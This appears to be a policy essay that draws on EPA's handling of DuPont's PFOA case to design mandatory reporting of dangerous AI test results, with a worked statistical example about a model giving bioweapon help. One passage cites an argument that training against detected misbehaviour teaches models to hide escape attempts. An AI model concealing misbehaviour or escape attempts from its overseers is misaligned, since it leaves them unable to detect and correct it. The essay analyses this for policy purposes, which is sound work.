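EPA's standard, which depends on what a suitably qualified employee has obtained, is harder to apply to AI companies because they automate much of their testing. One program may run a test overnight and another may grade the answers before any employee sees them. A company could avoid the duty by not looking if only human knowledge counted, but counting every stored answer would make it responsible for more text than its staff could read. The law could treat a result as obtained when the grading program flags it, and give the company a few days to have a person check it.

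Under Moran's bill, the seven days to report start when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has occurred. The bill doesn't specify whose belief matters, but it requires the report to include the date of discovery. DuPont's sheet of blood test results was undated, so EPA had to work out when the company had received them.

A 30-day reporting deadline may do little harm when the danger is a cancer that takes decades to develop, but 30 days could be a large part of the time an AI model is on sale. Seven days is more suitable and leaves time to repeat a test that gave a surprising result. The first report could be short, since the bill provides for companies to send further details as they learn them.

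### Who reads the reports

EPA accumulated a backlog of more than 3,000 reports, and the GenX case shows that even prompt reporting can achieve little. Kolt and colleagues say an agency needs security, technical competence, the authority and resources to respond, and independence before it receives such information. They expect governments to need time and talent to acquire all four.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would require a new under secretary of commerce to review every report from a developer. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, objects that the bill gives this official no budget and no power to demand documents. Moran's bill includes the power to inspect records and issue subpoenas, but it also provides no money.

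An AI office would not need many staff to handle the reports. EPA budgets only about two people's time for its section 8(e) reports. If an AI office received 100 reports a year and spent 80 hours on each, it would need about four people. Hiring them would be difficult, because they would need to understand both AI and, for example, virology, and AI companies can pay such people far more.

The office should also have to record its decision on each report, including any decision to do nothing. Moran's bill has a partial substitute. The department would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each report within 30 days, or within 48 hours if there was a continuing or imminent risk of serious harm, and they could at least ask what had happened to the report.

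A report is also more useful if the government can act on it. EPA often could not restrict a chemical even when it had the evidence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three current proposals, including the revised FRONTIER Act, that would let the government block dangerous models.

### What to keep secret

A reporting law for AI developers would have to allow more secrecy than TSCA does, because a detailed account of how testers got a model to explain a weapon could serve as instructions. EPA can usually publish a finding that a chemical causes tumors without helping anyone commit a crime. The AI law should still limit what companies can hide.

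Moran's bill would exempt the submitted information from public records laws. This exemption is simple and safe, but it would prevent the kind of outside scrutiny that exposed EPA's neglect of GenX. That scrutiny began with reports that a journalist could read online. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, suggests a better principle. Developers could remove sensitive details before publication, but not findings that merely make them look bad.

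Applied to a reporting duty, this could mean publishing a short notice 90 days after each report, naming the model, the kind of danger and the company's response. The method would stay secret. Other developers may need to know more, and sooner, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may also work against another's. Kolt and colleagues suggest hiding the reporting company's name from its competitors, although they concede others may guess it.

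### Penalties and old files

Moran's bill sets a maximum penalty of $2 million a day. The maximum would be $14.4 billion for a delay as long as the one in Count 1 against DuPont, and $20 million for the ten-day delay in Count 4, for which EPA charged $42,250. EPA's formula set low penalties for short delays, and most delays in AI will be short compared with DuPont's, so the Commerce Department would need a formula with a substantial fixed amount for any failure to report.

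The bill would not settle the dispute over time limits that weakened EPA's case. It makes each day of a continuing violation a separate offense, but does not define a failure to report as one. Congress could add that the duty lasts until the government has the information, and that the five-year limit for bringing a case starts only then.

The law should also cover results that companies already have. The 1991 audit had to offer low penalties because companies had been breaking the law, or might have been, for 14 years. Congress would not need to offer AI developers an amnesty, because the duty does not exist yet. It could require each developer to search its test records once, for models still in use and their direct predecessors, and submit what it finds within six months. The government should publish its guidance before that period begins. EPA postponed its guidance on contamination data,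 and the second half of its audit never happened.

### Protecting employees

According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would let members of the public report incidents but would not protect an employee who did so from dismissal. An earlier draft of the act included that protection. Anthropic's draft also includes it, but Moran's bill does not.

Protecting employees who report is necessary, but the PFOA case suggests that it may not be enough. TSCA protected employees who went to EPA, and several people at DuPont must have known about the blood results, yet EPA got the results twenty years later from an opposing lawyer. EPA advises companies to tell employees in writing whether they have reported a finding. This would be more useful as a requirement.

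### A worked example: 3 runs in 40

In a hypothetical case, a company has been selling a new AI model for a month. On Monday, June 7, 2027, its staff finish a test in which they asked the model 40 times, in separate conversations, for help with a difficult step in making a biological weapon. The company's biologists judge that the answers in 3 of the 40 runs would really help a beginner. The previous model gave no such answer in 40 runs. The test used the same safeguards that customers get.

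The new model gave dangerous help in 7.5 percent of runs, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 1.6 to 20.4 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). The old model's range is 0 to 8.8 percent. These ranges overlap, so the two models might be equally dangerous.

If they were, the three dangerous answers could have come from any of the 80 runs. The chance that all three would come from the new model is (40 × 39 × 38) ÷ (80 × 79 × 78), or 12 percent. The chance that all three would come from the same model, old or new, is 24 percent. Scientists usually call a difference statistically significant only if this figure is below 5 percent.

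That does not mean the models are probably the same. If we start by treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely for each model, the results imply a 94 percent probability that the new model has the higher rate. Someone who expected the models to be similar would get a lower probability, but would still think it more likely than before that the new one was worse.

The comparison with the old model also matters less than it seems, because three dangerous answers show that the new model can give this help. A user can ask repeatedly. If each attempt is independent and has a 7.5 percent chance of producing a dangerous answer, someone who tried 20 times would have a 79 percent chance of getting at least one. Even at 1.6 percent per attempt, the chance would be about 27 percent. However, a beginner might not recognize which answer was right.

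Under a general standard like section 8(e), the company should report. The possible harm is extremely serious, the model is on sale, and the records connect the answers with the model. The company can explain in its report that the difference is not statistically significant. The duty to report would be less clear if the staff had turned off the safeguards for the test and the normal version refused every time. The company could then argue that the public faced little risk, but that argument would be weak if users often got around the safeguards.

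Under a fixed list, the answer depends on the wording.

| Rule | Must the company report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | Yes | The evidence reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk |
| Moran's bill | Probably | The help must be "material" and pose serious risks, which the company could dispute |
| Dangerous help in any run | Yes | It happened three times |
| Dangerous help in at least 10 percent of runs | No | The rate was 7.5 percent |
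| Statistically significant increase over the previous model | No | The figure is 24 percent, not below 5 |
| A result that contradicts an earlier claim | Only if the company made one | It may have announced at release that the model refuses such requests |

The two numerical rules that let the company stay silent also give it a reason to test less. If the true rate is 7.5 percent, a company that runs the test only 10 times has a 46 percent chance of seeing no dangerous answers. DuPont's review of 31 workers had the same weakness. A list for AI should therefore require a report when any run shows one of the worst dangers, and the numbers should go in the report rather than determine whether one is required.

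The report would be due on June 14 under a seven-day deadline, or on July 7 under EPA's 30-day deadline. The company could run another 40 conversations with each model well before either deadline. If the rates stayed the same, the new model would have given 6 dangerous answers in 80 conversations and the other model none in 80, and the figure of 24 percent would fall to 3 percent. If the new model gave no further dangerous answers, the company would still have to report the first three, but the government would have good reason to worry less.

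### Where the comparison with chemicals is weak

Toxicologists have standard tests, such as the LD50, and decades of experience relating their results to human illness. AI researchers have little comparable. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper on measuring how much a model increases a person's ability to do harm, concludes that existing studies are too few and too inconsistent to guide policy with confidence. Toxicology was not fully settled either, since experts still disagreed in 2004 about whether one sample of cord blood was significant. But EPA can give companies some numerical thresholds, while an AI agency would start with very few.

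The results of an AI test also depend a lot on how the company runs it. The same model may refuse a plain request but answer a cleverly worded one, or fail at a task until the testers give it a search tool. Animal tests vary too, but a reporting law doesn't change how rats react to a chemical, while it could change how developers train a model. *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that when developers train a model to stop misbehavior they have detected, they mostly teach it to misbehave less visibly. If the government counts every reported escape attempt against the company, a model that hides its attempts could look like an improvement. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it is a good reason to reward prompt reports and to examine how a company made a reported problem go away.

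PFOA harmed people through the water they drank, but a dangerous AI model may cause no harm until somebody misuses it. Its risk therefore depends on how many people want to make a weapon and how capable they already are. A developer can test what its model does, but it has no equivalent of a blood test to show how many people have been exposed to the danger. The government may know more than the developer about who is trying to make weapons. This strengthens the case for reporting, because neither can estimate the risk alone.

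Companies also replace AI models much faster than chemicals. DuPont used PFOA for decades, while a finding about an AI model may concern a product that the company is about to replace. This makes any single report less valuable. But an early warning may prevent more of the harm, because a developer can add a safeguard or withdraw an online model in a day, and nobody can remove PFOA from a river that quickly. Published weights are an exception because the developer cannot recall the copies.

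### Objections

Companies might flood the government with trivial reports to protect themselves, as some probably did in 1991. This is less worrying with AI because there are few leading developers, but they can run thousands of tests for the price of one long animal study. The agency could require companies to combine all findings about the same model and danger into one report and rank them by seriousness. That would probably keep the volume manageable, though companies could still hide a bad result in a long report.

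Many of the warnings would be false. If a company compares a new model with an equally safe predecessor on 50 tests, and each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly showing a difference, it should expect two or three false alarms. The best defense of the duty is that a false alarm does little harm if the company can correct it before the government publishes anything. For example, 3M's finding of eye defects in rats turned out to be a laboratory error, and reporting it to EPA would have done little harm. But if officials overreact to first reports, such as by ordering a model off the market after one unrepeated test, companies will stop sending early results.

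No measure completely removes the danger of leaks. Companies can leave the most sensitive details out of their reports and let officials read those details on company premises, as the FRONTIER Act would allow for auditors. But even a short description is enough to show a thief which model to steal, and under Moran's bill ten politicians would hear about every report. The company's own files are already a target, so reporting adds to an existing risk. The extra risk seems worth taking for most findings, but for a few the company should telephone the agency and write down as little as possible.

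Companies also worry that a report will be used against them in court. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that report, and Moran's bill offers a great deal of it. Under the bill, nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that sent it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Governments also could not use the information to regulate the company, but they could use it to prevent a risk to public safety. These two uses are hard to tell apart, since most safety regulation is meant to prevent risks.

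It would be better to protect the report but not the facts in it. People who sue could still get the original test records, as Bilott got DuPont's laboratory results. That access matters because lawsuits cost DuPont far more than EPA's penalty did. But companies would still have reason to fear reporting, and as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge, some developers may test less thoroughly if they have to disclose the results. Legal protection can't solve that problem without taking too much from the people harmed, so the government would have to require the most important tests.

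Small companies' objections are weakest against a law that requires only reporting, because they would have to report only what they already know. EPA estimates that a section 8(e) report costs about $5,100. A start-up may not employ a biologist who can tell whether a model's answer is dangerous, but the agency could offer to review uncertain cases. The burden becomes serious when the law also requires audits. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, industry critics of an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act objected to its audits and data-sharing requirements. Congress could limit audits to the largest developers and still require every company that builds or modifies a covered model to report what it finds.

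Some legislators would rather have the government test the models. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would normally have 30 days to examine a model before release. Government testers do not share a company's interest in a good result, but they would have only a month with a model that its developer had studied for much longer. They would also miss whatever the company discovered after release, unless the company had a duty to tell them.
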